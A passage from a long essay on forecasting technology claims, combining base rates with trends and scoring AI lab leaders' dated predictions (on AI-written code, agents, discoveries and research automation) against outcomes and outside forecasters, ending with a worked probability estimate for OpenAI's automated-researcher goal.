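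Trends are more useful for forecasting technologies than share prices, because technologies usually have more inertia. Suppose a founder claims that within twelve months her robot will finish 99 out of 100 household chores without help. Two years ago it failed at 64 chores in 100, and now it fails at 4, so the failure rate has halved every six months. If that continues, it will reach 1 in 100 in twelve months, as she claims. But only 10 percent of bold hardware claims with deadlines come true on time. Should the forecaster rely on the trend or the 10 percent base rate?

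The forecaster can combine the base rate with a measured trend by checking how often past claims had a similar trend behind them. Suppose 10 of 100 past claims came true. A measured trend pointed to the promised date for 6 of those 10, but for only 9 of the 90 that failed.

| | Came true on time | Missed | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend pointed to the promised date | 6 | 9 | 40% |
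| No such trend | 4 | 81 | 5% |
| All claims | 10 | 90 | 10% |

Her claim belongs in the first row, so its chance is 40 percent. The 10 percent figure was low partly because most of the claims in the file had nothing measurable to support them. With no trend, her chance would be about 5 percent, half of what the forecaster started with. The trend has a likelihood ratio of 6, far more than the 1.4 to 1.6 that her success in payments was worth. (The 40 percent rests on 15 invented cases, and a real file might not contain many more.)

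The trend also helps estimate the length of a delay, while a frequency gives only the chance of missing the date. If the failure rate starts halving every nine months instead of every six, the robot will reach the target in 18 months, and if it halves once a year, the robot will take 24.

Trends can stop without much warning. Intel released its first 1 GHz processor in 2000 and a 3.8 GHz one in late 2004. Anyone extending that trend would have predicted about 30 GHz by early 2012. The fastest desktop processors that year ran at about 4 GHz, because much faster chips would have overheated. An engineer who understood the heat problem in 2004 could have made a better forecast. A forecast for the robot similarly depends on what produced each halving. If the last four came from collecting more training data, and the company can still collect more, a fifth is plausible. If they came from removing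 difficult chores from the test, the trend is no use for predicting the next one.

A forecaster also has to choose which trend to extend, which raises the reference class problem again. The robot's failures may be halving while its price hardly moves, and customers care about both. Its failure rate may also differ between the company's test kitchen and a home with a dog. It is usually best to extend the trend that is improving most slowly among those the claim depends on.

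More elaborate models don't necessarily help. Manheim describes people forecasting COVID deaths who moved from a straight line to an exponential curve, and then to a model of how infections spread. They ran the last one a hundred times and got a narrow range, which they trusted too much. Then schools reopened or people became more careful, and the true figure fell outside the range. The people using cruder methods had left more room for surprises because they knew their methods were crude.

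### When a person's own projects are the class

Sometimes the best comparison is the same person's earlier work. In a 2002 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, students expected to finish an assignment ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. They told the researchers that they usually finished such work one day before the deadline. Students have written so many essays under similar conditions that they hardly need other people's records to predict when they will finish.

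Founders seldom have a record long enough to outweigh the base rate. In the shrinkage formula, a person's own results count for more than the group's once she has made more than k attempts. For taking a company public, k was probably between 6 and 36, and very few people start even six companies. For delivery dates, the earlier example used a k of 2, so three past projects would outweigh the group. But that k was only an assumption, and even several past projects leave a lot of uncertainty.

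Suppose, as in the earlier example, that projects typically take twice as long as promised and one in five is on time. Suppose also that the spread comes entirely from luck, and that the founder's past projects took, on average, three times as long as she promised. The table shows the range in which her long-run slip factor probably lies.

| Past projects with a promised date | Her long-run slip factor is probably between |
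|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 and 15 |
| 4 | 1.3 and 6.7 |
| 8 | 1.7 and 5.3 |
| 25 | 2.2 and 4.1 |

A single past project by a founder is almost useless by itself. Eight projects are enough to show that she tends to be late, but not whether she is worse than other founders. With 25, the forecaster can say that she is probably later than the typical factor of 2, and can mostly ignore other founders' projects. If founders differ in how late they are, some of the spread isn't luck and the ranges are somewhat narrower.

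The past projects also have to resemble the next one. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket has flown hundreds of times, so anyone estimating whether its next launch will succeed can use its own record and ignore other rockets. That record would have been little help in predicting when Starship would reach orbit. If the payments founder has released 25 software updates with promised dates, her record is useful for predicting when she will release the 26th, but not when she will release a robot.

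The robot project's own record may be a better reference class. A company that sets a target every fortnight, such as a working wrist or 50 hours without a fall, will have about 25 dated targets after a year, all from the same team and on the same machine. If those took one and a half times as long as planned, her twelve-month forecast becomes 18 months. This record can still mislead, as the early pace misled Kahneman's textbook team. The first targets were probably the easy ones, and the company can't control how long a safety regulator takes.

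## What AI lab leaders predicted and how it turned out

AI lab leaders attach dates to their predictions more often than most founders do, and enough of those dates have passed to score the predictions roughly. These leaders have outstanding records as builders. Sam Altman runs OpenAI and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, and Musk started the AI company xAI in 2023.

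The table lists seven claims by these leaders, their staff or their companies. Either the deadline for the claim has passed or the company has already met it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task with many steps by itself.

| Who and when | What would happen | By | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | About the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | The first agents "may" join the workforce | End of 2025 | Partly true of programming, missed elsewhere |
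| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of the code | June to September 2025 | Missed, then roughly true at Anthropic in 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all of the code | March 2026 | Missed on company-wide figures |
| Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic, 2025 | Models work alone for eight-hour days | Mid-2026 | Met, if finishing half the tasks is enough |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI makes "very small discoveries" | 2026 | Met and far exceeded |
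| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |

### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made his claim about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He added that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how to design it and whether the design was secure. He was therefore predicting that AI would write the code, not that programmers would be out of work by the autumn.

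Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. About seven months later, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, using the reading most favourable to him, which counts only Anthropic's own code. From public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, it estimated that AI wrote about half the lines the company merged, meaning lines added to the code that other staff use or that the company might release. Amodei had just told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all the company's code, he said it held on many teams but not uniformly.

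Later figures were higher, but they measured different things.

| Date | What was counted | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Lines merged at Anthropic, estimated by Redwood Research | About 50% |
| January 2026 | Anthropic's code, according to its spokesperson | 70 to 90% |
| May 2026 | Lines merged at Anthropic, by its own count | Over 80% |
| Mid-2026 | All code including scripts and experiments, estimated by its leaders | 90% or more |

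The January figure is from Nolan (2026), *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. In the same article, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, put the company's share at "pretty much 100%". Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* applies the spokesperson's range to code written "with Claude Code assistance", which could include code that a person mostly wrote. The last two rows are from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which explains that the count of merged lines is conservative because the company's tracking has gaps and some of the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude came from other automatic tools.

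Measured by merged lines of code, Anthropic may still have been short of 90 percent after 14 months, which would be a slip factor of at least 2.3 against the six months Amodei allowed. Redwood Research expected reaching 90 percent to take nine to fifteen months. But if one-off scripts count, it thought the share was already closer to 90 percent than to 50 in October 2025, so by that measure the claim was nearly on time.

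If Amodei meant all professional programmers, his claim looks much less accurate, but the figures people usually cite against it are too old to settle the matter. Nolan notes that Microsoft's chief executive said AI wrote about 30 percent of his company's code, but that was in April 2025, a month after Amodei spoke. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a paper in *Science*, estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of the functions that American developers posted in one programming language to the code-sharing site GitHub. According to the Complexity Science Hub, which led the research, the estimate is for the end of 2024.

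The graders disagree too. The blogger jessicata, who scores AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, marked the claim false "in the relevant sense", adding that a count of lines is not a relevant measure. The blogger John Gruber had expected to laugh at Amodei on the anniversary, but concluded in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that Amodei was not exactly right, and that his only mistake was putting it too simply.

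Redwood Research interpreted the original claim as a 65 percent chance within six months, which leaves 35 percent for a later date. Its analyst had expected a later date and thinks that a fair contest would have won them a little over one bit from Amodei, meaning that the analyst would have given slightly more than twice as much probability to what happened. This likelihood ratio of about 2 is real evidence in the sceptic's favour, but one good call by Amodei could easily reverse it.

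Amodei's statement in October that he had been right is more worrying than his missed prediction. Few people had better access to the figures, but he overstated the share of Anthropic's code that AI was writing at the time. A forecaster who relies on a leader's private knowledge assumes that the leader reports it accurately, and Amodei didn't, at least until the interviewer pressed him.

### Smarter than any one human

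In April 2024, Musk told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's wealth fund, that he guessed AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). BusinessLive (2024) quotes a looser version from the same interview, "probably next year, within two years", which gave him until April 2026.

The verdict is much the same for either date. jessicata marked the claim "mostly false" and added that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to evaluate. AI was already better than almost anyone at some things, such as competition mathematics, and worse than most people at others. A generous grader could say that a model is smarter than any one human because no single person knows as much. But the claim failed if "smarter" has its ordinary meaning, that a model can do whatever the smartest person can do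 with their mind. Even Anthropic, which has an incentive to promote its models' abilities, reported in *When AI builds itself* in mid-2026 that large gaps remained between its models and people in judging which goals to pursue.

### Agents in the workforce

In a January 2025 blog post quoted by VentureBeat (2025), Altman wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change companies' output. The word "may" means the sentence can't strictly be wrong, but Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about work, treats it as a bold prediction that failed. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport also quotes a more concrete prediction from OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, who expected ChatGPT to start doing things in the real world for its users, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

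OpenAI did release an agent in July 2025 that could book a trip, but Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that it struggled to get widespread use. By contrast, they note that Claude Code, a programming agent, was earning more than $500 million in annualised revenue by September 2025, after its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Anthropic reports that as its own engineers used the tool more, code changes completed per engineer per day rose by 67 percent.

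So agents did change the output of at least one company, which itself makes agents. Altman wrote "companies", and he probably meant more than AI laboratories. It seems fair to say he was right about one occupation and early about the rest, but it's hard to say how early, because nobody knows how widely companies would have had to use agents to fulfil his prediction.

### Claims that came true

Schrittwieser's claim is the easiest to check, because METR, a non-profit research group outside his company, measures what he predicted. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. In 2025 Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to work by themselves for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. Anthropic reports that one of its models managed 12-hour tasks by METR's measure in about March 2026. But an employer might want a model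 that succeeds more than half the time, and at 80 percent reliability the best models had reached only about three hours by April.

He made his forecast by extrapolating a published trend, which a careful outsider could also have done. OpenAI's claims are harder for outsiders to judge.

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI research intern by September 2026, and warned that it might totally fail. In September 2026 the company said it had met the goal. OpenAI chose the goal, decided what "intern" meant and judged the result, so its announcement is weaker evidence than METR's measurement. (The data it has since published on its own research tasks give outsiders something to check.)

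OpenAI was much too cautious about when AI would make significant discoveries. According to jessicata, the company said in 2025 that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. The problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's forecast for significant discoveries was more than a year too late, even though the company knew its own models best.

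The best-known AI success of 2025 was the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as the only hit among its five settled forecasts, but credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had bet on it against the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky doesn't run a lab, and he said only that the chance was at least 16 percent, compared with Christiano's 8. He still deserves some credit under the odds form of Bayes' rule, because the result was at least twice as probable on his view as on Christiano's. Redwood Research's author gained the same size of advantage over Amodei.

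### Dates that move

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, argues that their leaders face no consequences for missing predicted dates because journalists don't check. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) opens with Musk's forecast from April 2024, presented as if it were new, and then reveals its date. Musk's latest forecast, from 31 August 2026, was that AI would do anything digital "at a superhuman level by the end of next year". He had moved his date from 2025 to 2027 without mentioning the old one.

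In 2025, between those two statements, he said that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". That deadline is now less than four weeks away. His date for superhuman AI slipped by 24 months in the 29 months after the first forecast, a ratio of about 0.8. The ratio for driverless cars was 0.9. The three claims are worded differently, and a harder target would justify a later date, but the 2026 claim covers only digital work and is, if anything, easier to meet than the 2025 one.

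Marcus says that Musk's errors are always of the kind that raises his companies' share prices. He also says he twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet and got no reply. He complains that the technology news site The Information reported Musk's forecasts about robots without evaluating them, and that an interviewer for *TIME* didn't challenge Altman's large claims. He thinks Amodei and Hassabis often go unchallenged as well.

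Marcus's case is strong against Musk and weaker against the others. In the Altman remark he objects to most, Altman said that a year earlier he had not thought OpenAI was on a short path to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but that he now thought it might be. Altman was admitting a change of mind, which is what Marcus wants from Musk. OpenAI's forecast about small discoveries was also wrong in the direction less flattering to the company.

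Hassabis and Legg have made few claims that anyone can score yet. In autumn 2024 Hassabis said artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people in all areas, was about ten years away, and by January 2025 he was saying three to five. He has said he would be convinced by, for example, a system that could have come up with relativity from what Einstein knew. Legg said in 2025 that there was a 50 percent chance of AGI within three years. He had already named 2028 on his blog in 2011, so his date has not changed in 14 years, while Musk's has moved by almost a year each year. Legg's date may still be wrong, but because he has kept to it, what happens by 2028 will be a proper test of his forecast.

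Redwood Research argued that Amodei's claim about code drew criticism because it was specific enough to check, and warned that leaders will stop giving numbers if critics attack only those who do. It also praised him for making predictions at all, and asked for more that cover the next 3 to 12 months and have clear rules for judging whether they came true.

### How outside forecasters did

A leader's record means little unless we know how other people did on similar questions. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) looked back over 18 months and concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who assumed that what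 the leaders expected in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

These are some of the forecasts behind his ranking. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult math problems with answers that a computer can check.

| What they forecast | Who | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | Median of about 2054 | September 2026 |
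| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Task length that AI manages 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd himself | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |

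The researchers' median forecast was 2054, almost 30 years away, but success came in 21 months. A median is the date by which they thought success was as likely as not, and someone can hold that view while giving a few percent to the next two years. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, put the chance at 7 percent by December 2027. A 7 percent event is surprising, but it discredits a forecast only alongside other evidence. Todd supplies some, noting that by October 2026 AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

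The two companies account for revenue differently, but the superforecasters' revenue forecast was too low under either method. Even by each company's own figure, their combined annualised revenue was about $118 billion by the autumn.

Todd blames his misses on two habits. He often forecast halfway between the faster AI progress that began in 2024 and the slower trend before it. That was sensible in early 2025, when nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. He also underestimated how quickly a steady trend raises a score once it is no longer near zero. If a model's score doubles from 2 percent to 4, a later step of the same size may take it from 10 percent to 20, but he had been expecting something nearer to 12.

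He has a stake in the result, because critics had said his March 2025 article uncritically accepted the companies' hype, and his comparison supports the article. But he published his own errors, including a forecast that may prove too high, of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026. Like most forecasters, he expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

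Forecasters underestimated AI progress in two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants in the institute's 2022 tournament underestimated AI's chance of olympiad gold. They also expected much lower scores than it achieved on three standard tests, including one of competition mathematics and one of knowledge across many subjects. The newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and Todd took part. He forecast that AI would score 23 percent on a test of competitive programming by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast of every group on the panel, but AI had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

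Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's blog post on the panel's forecast of when AI will out-forecast superforecasters is less nuanced than the full report. That is a reasonable complaint about the summary, but it doesn't affect the scores on mathematics and programming, where the gap is too wide to be explained by missing nuance.

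### Outsiders who came close

Other outside forecasters did much better. Early in 2025 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its followers to make forecasts for the year. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the answers of 421 people, most of them early in their careers. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
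|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering (1 = a human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

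Both sets of forecasts included FrontierMath. The AI Digest's followers predicted a top score of 40 percent by the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. Months later, Todd predicted 32 percent for a deadline a year further off, and he was still more optimistic than most of the institute's panel. The followers had no inside information, but they knew that the top score had just jumped from 2 percent to 24 percent, and they expected similar gains to continue.

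Their revenue forecasts were worse. The survey gave an outdated revenue figure of $4.7 billion, when the true total was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI points out that even from the correct starting point, many respondents' assumption that revenue would double or triple each year would have led to a forecast of at most about $19 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. They also overestimated how much the public would worry, so their tendency to expect AI to be a big deal made their forecasts more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others.

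*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, went further than any of these. It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. One of its writers was Daniel Kokotajlo, the critic of the term "outside view", who had worked at OpenAI until 2024 and so was only partly an outsider. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by comparing how fast each quantity had moved with the pace in the scenario. They estimated that overall progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026, when they had more data.

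Progress at 65 percent of the expected pace takes 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5, times as long as expected, and that ratio is the slip factor. At 75 percent, the slip factor is about 1.3. Under Todd's rule, something company leaders expect in six months takes six to eighteen, which gives a slip factor of 1 to 3. The near-term numbers in the most extreme well-known scenario of 2025 were therefore closer to the truth than the leaders' predictions typically were.

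Progress ran at 65 percent of the predicted pace under the headline method, which averages over categories, and at 75 percent when averaged over individual predictions. Results for individual predictions varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. On a standard test of fixing software bugs, the best score was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, and it reached 74.5 percent. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario and did all of the grading itself, later put the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent.

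Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that all of this makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were, because figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter real research tasks than benchmarks and *AI 2027* would imply. Benchmarks probably do overstate usefulness, since test problems are tidier than real work. Revenue is harder to explain away. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario's most dramatic claims, about AI research speeding itself up, don't fall due until 2027, and its accuracy about 2025 is little evidence for them.

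### Which claims get counted

The leaders look nearly right on some lists and almost always wrong on others. AI Forecast Ledger finds that one of its five settled forecasts came true. The five are one claim each by Musk, Altman and Amodei, the olympiad bet, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would outperform radiologists within five years. jessicata graded 11 predictions about 2025 and marked one correct and one partly correct. The only failed prediction that was too cautious was her own.

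jessicata warns readers about this pattern. People who make striking predictions about next year are usually people who expect a lot from AI, so a list of striking predictions will contain mostly overestimates even in a year when the typical expert underestimates. The researcher who thought a famous mathematics problem would last until 2054 made no bold claim for a blogger to collect. She just filled in a survey.

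The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) sorts its entries into only two groups, falsified and open. Because it leaves out forecasts that came true, it can't be used to calculate a hit rate. Its first entry is from 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, 3.9 times as long as they predicted, which is a good reason to be wary of dates from AI pioneers.

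Scorers also seldom list successful predictions that drew little attention. At the event where he talked about code, Amodei said that Anthropic's models might that year reach the company's third safety level, at which a model could help an unskilled person make biological weapons. Two months later, Anthropic applied that level's safeguards to a new model because the company could no longer rule out that danger. Neither the Ledger nor jessicata scored Amodei's claim, perhaps because he hedged it and nobody had ridiculed it.

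AI sceptics also make claims that can be checked later. Luu scored the predictions of Ed Zitron, one of the most cited sceptics, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Its revenue then grew from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025. Marcus's record is mixed. jessicata marked him correct that no AI system would pass more than four of his ten test challenges by the end of 2025, though a commenter thought the newest models could probably pass one more than she had credited. But Todd reports that when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast AI's breakthrough in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

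The wording of a claim matters as much as its selection. "Smarter", "join the workforce" and "intern" have no agreed meaning, so a grader's opinion of the speaker can decide whether a prediction that uses them counts as met. The Ledger graded Hinton on whether the number of radiologists fell, and the number rose by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023. He actually said that AI would do better than radiologists, which is a different question from whether hospitals would stop hiring them. Companies can also change the measures a prediction depends on. The AI Digest's survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' powers of persuasion from medium to high, but OpenAI removed that category from its safety framework in April 2025, so the question had no answer.

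The other problem is that Todd's comparison covers 18 months of unusually fast progress. The mathematics scores, programming scores, task lengths and revenue all rose for largely the same reason, so they amount to little more than one test, as do a founder's three successes during a single boom. If progress had returned to the slower trend, the same comparison would have favored forecasters who predicted that in 2025.

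### Knowledge, influence or a lean

If the leaders really did forecast near-term questions better than most outsiders, they may have known something outsiders didn't, made their own forecasts come true, or been enthusiasts at a time when enthusiastic forecasts happened to be right. Only the first explanation is a reason to trust them about events outside their control.

Leaders see models months before the public does, and experts, who are closer to the work, beat superforecasters. But the AI Digest's followers used public information to make forecasts that matched the FrontierMath results. Even with inside knowledge, Amodei overstated how much of Anthropic's code AI was writing, and OpenAI was too cautious in expecting only very small discoveries in 2026. Leaders have the clearest advantage in forecasting revenue, because a chief executive knows this month's sales, while the survey's respondents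 were using a figure several months old. That helps explain why Amodei's forecast about overtaking OpenAI held up so well.

Influence over the outcome explains some of the rest. Anthropic's engineers have reasons to use Claude as much as they can, including testing the product they sell, and Redwood Research suggests this pushes up the share of code that AI writes without making the engineers much faster. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write. OpenAI could put staff and computing power into its research intern until it had something that fit the description. But influence has limits, since scores on the software bug test fell short of what the forecasters expected even though, according to Epoch AI, some people at AI companies work specifically on raising them.

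A bias towards predicting fast progress is the hardest kind of bias to distinguish from knowledge. Suppose an informed leader correctly says whether the next 18 months will be fast or slow 80 percent of the time, while a booster always says fast. If progress turns out fast, the informed leader had an 80 percent chance of predicting it and the booster 100 percent, a likelihood ratio of 0.8. A forecaster who thought the leader was equally likely to be informed or a booster should therefore lower the chance that the leader is informed from 50 percent to 44 after a correct prediction of fast progress. A second such prediction would lower it again.

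Musk's forecasts are the closest thing to a controlled comparison between technologies, since he is equally optimistic about all of them. His predictions about cars missed their dates by larger and larger factors. His AI forecast looks less foolish mainly because AI advanced faster than cars did. If AI had stalled in 2025, that forecast would look about as bad as the ones about cars.

The lean also helped to decide who became a lab leader. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled that in 2019 and 2020 he and his future co-founders were among the first to see that AI models kept improving as they got more data and computing power. They had measured the trend in models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, forecast that it would continue up to models costing billions, and built a company on that forecast. It was an excellent forecast, and much better evidence of Amodei's judgement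 than anything he has said about dates. But people who made the opposite forecast didn't found AI laboratories, and if the trend had broken in 2021, Anthropic would be a forgotten failure. Choosing forecasters because they run AI companies in 2026 therefore means choosing people who were optimistic when optimism was correct.

The slip factors suggest less foresight than the ranking does. Leaders whose six-month forecasts take six to eighteen months have slip factors of 1 to 3, roughly the same as thesis students and opera houses. They beat the researchers by such a wide margin partly because their questions were about nearer events. A leader who is wrong by a factor of two on a six-month claim misses by six months, while a researcher asked about a distant breakthrough can miss by 28 years.

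A leader who was informed rather than merely enthusiastic would sometimes expect less than other people and be right. None of the seven claims in the table is an example of this. In the only modest one, OpenAI expected very small discoveries later than they came.

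## Working through an AI leader's timeline claim

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Musk says AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Nobody can score either claim yet, but a forecaster can give each a probability. The forecaster should separate the guessed inputs from the counted ones so that anyone who disagrees with a guess can replace it and see how the probability changes.

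### What OpenAI would have to build

Altman announced this goal and the research intern goal in October 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the researcher as a system that can work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend). That description is too loose to score, since a tool that fixes bugs in researchers' code also furthers progress.

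In the same post, OpenAI said it had met the intern goal, defining an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were finishing only 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. OpenAI's claim still fits its definition, which doesn't require working without help or set a success rate. But with a definition this loose, OpenAI could announce an automated researcher in March 2028 with almost any system it has by then.

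Outsiders could check a stricter version of the claim. By 31 March 2028, an independent evaluator would give an OpenAI system 20 open research problems, each of which would take a skilled researcher about a month. People would set the goals and review the results but not step in along the way. The claim would hold if researchers who didn't know who had done the work rated at least half of the results as good as a competent colleague's. The number of problems, their length and the pass mark are all judgements. The length matters most, and is meant to make the job clearly bigger than an intern's.

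### A starting probability

Two reference classes seem relevant. The first is dated claims about AI by lab leaders and their staff. Of the seven in the earlier table, three came true on time, or 43 percent. That rate is probably too high, because those claims had less time to go wrong and OpenAI itself judged whether one of them came true. The second class is ambitious products announced years ahead. Musk met one of eight such dates, or 12.5 percent, which is probably too low because he is famous for being late.

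The plain average of the two rates is 28 percent, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 25 percent. Starting at 25 percent means odds of 1 to 3.

Developments that lab leaders expected in the near term have mostly taken one to three times as long as they said. Applying this slip factor to OpenAI's 29-month timeline gives a range from March 2028 to January 2033. If there is a 25 percent chance of success by March 2028 and a 25 percent chance that it comes after January 2033 (the second figure is a guess), the midpoint is a slip factor of about 1.7, which gives December 2029.

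A factor measured over months may not hold over years. If AI improves at two-thirds of the expected speed, the factor is 1.5 for both a six-month claim and a six-year claim. But short claims are usually about something that half works already, while a claim about 2028 depends on steps that nobody has taken, and one unsolved step can delay everything after it. OpenAI expects a version of this problem, in which the tasks agents do worst take up more of people's time and become the bottleneck as agents take over more of its research. On the other hand, if agents speed up research, progress would be faster in the second half of the period than in the first, and the factor could fall below 1.

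The range of 1 to 3 also comes from 18 unusually fast months. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues, without claiming to be sure, that OpenAI's recent jump was mostly a one-off. The user thinks the company failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, then fixed the problem and got two years of research gains at once. If this is right, the pace of 2026 is a poor guide to 2027.

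### OpenAI's numbers on its own agents

OpenAI published a second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the report estimates how often agents complete the tasks researchers give them without human intervention. The last column below extends the trend in the odds of success to March 2028.

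| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 | March 2028, if the trend holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 92% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 92% |

In seven months the odds of success on the longer tasks rose from 0.15 to 0.54, a factor of 3.6. Another 17 months at that pace would raise them to about 12, which is a 92 percent probability of success.

The stricter version of the claim requires the agents to solve month-long problems, so the forecaster also has to guess how much harder those are. Doubling the length of a task divided the odds of success by 2 in March and by about 1.6 in October. Going from six hours to a working month of 168 hours takes nearly five doublings. At the October rate, the agents would succeed on 57 percent of month-long problems in March 2028, and at the March rate on 30 percent. The claim requires 50 percent, so the extrapolation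 is inconclusive.

It is also fragile because OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period, and researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to delegate. If that explains half of the improvement, the range drops to between 8 and 22 percent.

The assumption that each doubling in task length is equally hard is less worrying than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 software tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. But difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling except between 2 and 30 minutes.

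A bigger problem is that research takes judgement as well as stamina. OpenAI's agents passed 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of the coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". In November METR tested judgement directly in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

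There is also good evidence on the other side. OpenAI's staff credited people with the ideas they sampled from GPT-6 Astra, but said its coding agent had helped produce key pretraining insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. At Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, by a measure that relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8), probably mostly because of AI's help. However, METR had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

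### Naam's objection

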